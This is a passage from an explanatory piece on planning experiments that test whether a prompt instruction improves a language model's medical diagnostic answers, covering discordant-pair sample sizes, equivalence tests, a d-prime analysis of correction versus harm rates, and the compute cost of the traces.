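Of the 18 percent of answers that changed with the instruction, 12 points would have changed anyway, and 1 more comes with any added text of that length. That leaves about 5 points attributable to the instruction's content. Without the other two arms, all 18 would seem to be the instruction's effect. The review request would show how much of the 5 points comes from being asked to look again. If answers differed on 17 percent of cases with that request, the call for alternatives would account for only 1 point.

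The 5 points are changes, which could be for better or worse. To find the net gain, the researcher counts the cases that only one of two arms gets right. Statisticians call these pairs discordant. If *D* is the share of discordant cases and *g* is the net gain in accuracy, the number of cases needed is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *D* / *g*².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, and Al Essa and colleagues used it to plan their experiment. Suppose the instruction corrects 10.5 percent of all cases and spoils 7.5 percent. Then *D* is 18 percent, the net gain is 3 points, and *n* = 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.03², or about 1,570 cases.

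If the model says prostate cancer in one arm and stomach cancer in the other, and both are wrong, the case counts as a changed answer but not as a discordant one. The share of changed answers is therefore an upper limit on *D*. If 4 of the 18 percentage points were changes of this kind, *D* would be 14 percent and the experiment would need about 1,220 cases. A comparison between the instruction and the filler has its own *D*, which a small pilot could estimate.

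Fewer cases are enough to show that the instruction changes answers at all. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect changes beyond a model's usual variation between runs. To detect a rise from 13 to 18 percent in the share of answers that change, the formula requires about 390 cases. It treats the 13 percent as exactly known, although that figure is also an estimate. If changes in the two arms are unrelated, allowing for uncertainty in both percentages raises the number to about 820. An experiment of that size could easily show that an instruction changes a model's answers without showing whether it improves them.

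Showing that an instruction only lengthens the justification takes slightly more cases, because the researcher has to show that accuracy doesn't change. This requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen beforehand. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since a small experiment will often miss one. Gupta and colleagues used equivalence tests for some of their null results. With *D* at 18 percent and a limit of 3 points in either direction, the test needs about 1,710 cases if the true effect is zero.

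A higher correction rate might also mean only that the model changes its answers more readily. Kou and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether "wait" signals an error. They gave models partial solutions with and without a planted mistake, and computed

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a word such as "wait" after a mistake, a false alarm is the same word after correct work, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The same formula works with the correction rate in place of hits and the harm rate in place of false alarms. Suppose the correction rate is 10 percent with the filler and 20 percent with the instruction, while the harm rate rises from 4.3 to 10 percent. Then *d*′ is about 0.44 in both arms. The model has become more willing to change its answers but no better at telling which ones are wrong.

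Running each of the 1,570 cases once in each of three versions and six arms, including the first plain run, produces 28,260 reasoning traces. Forcing an answer at eleven points in each trace adds about 311,000 short completions. This is feasible with an open model, and the chemistry trial generated 160,000 answers at each stage of training. Twenty runs per case would require twenty times as many traces and completions, so the researcher might repeat runs only for a subset of cases. Repeated runs give a better estimate for each case but can't replace new cases, because they reuse the same vignette.

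Writing the cases would be harder than running them. Al Essa and colleagues used 12 vignettes, which two specialists had prepared from real patients. A researcher could start with puzzles or arithmetic problems, where a program can generate thousands of cases with a misleading cue and a known answer. They could then use a smaller medical set to check whether the result carries over.
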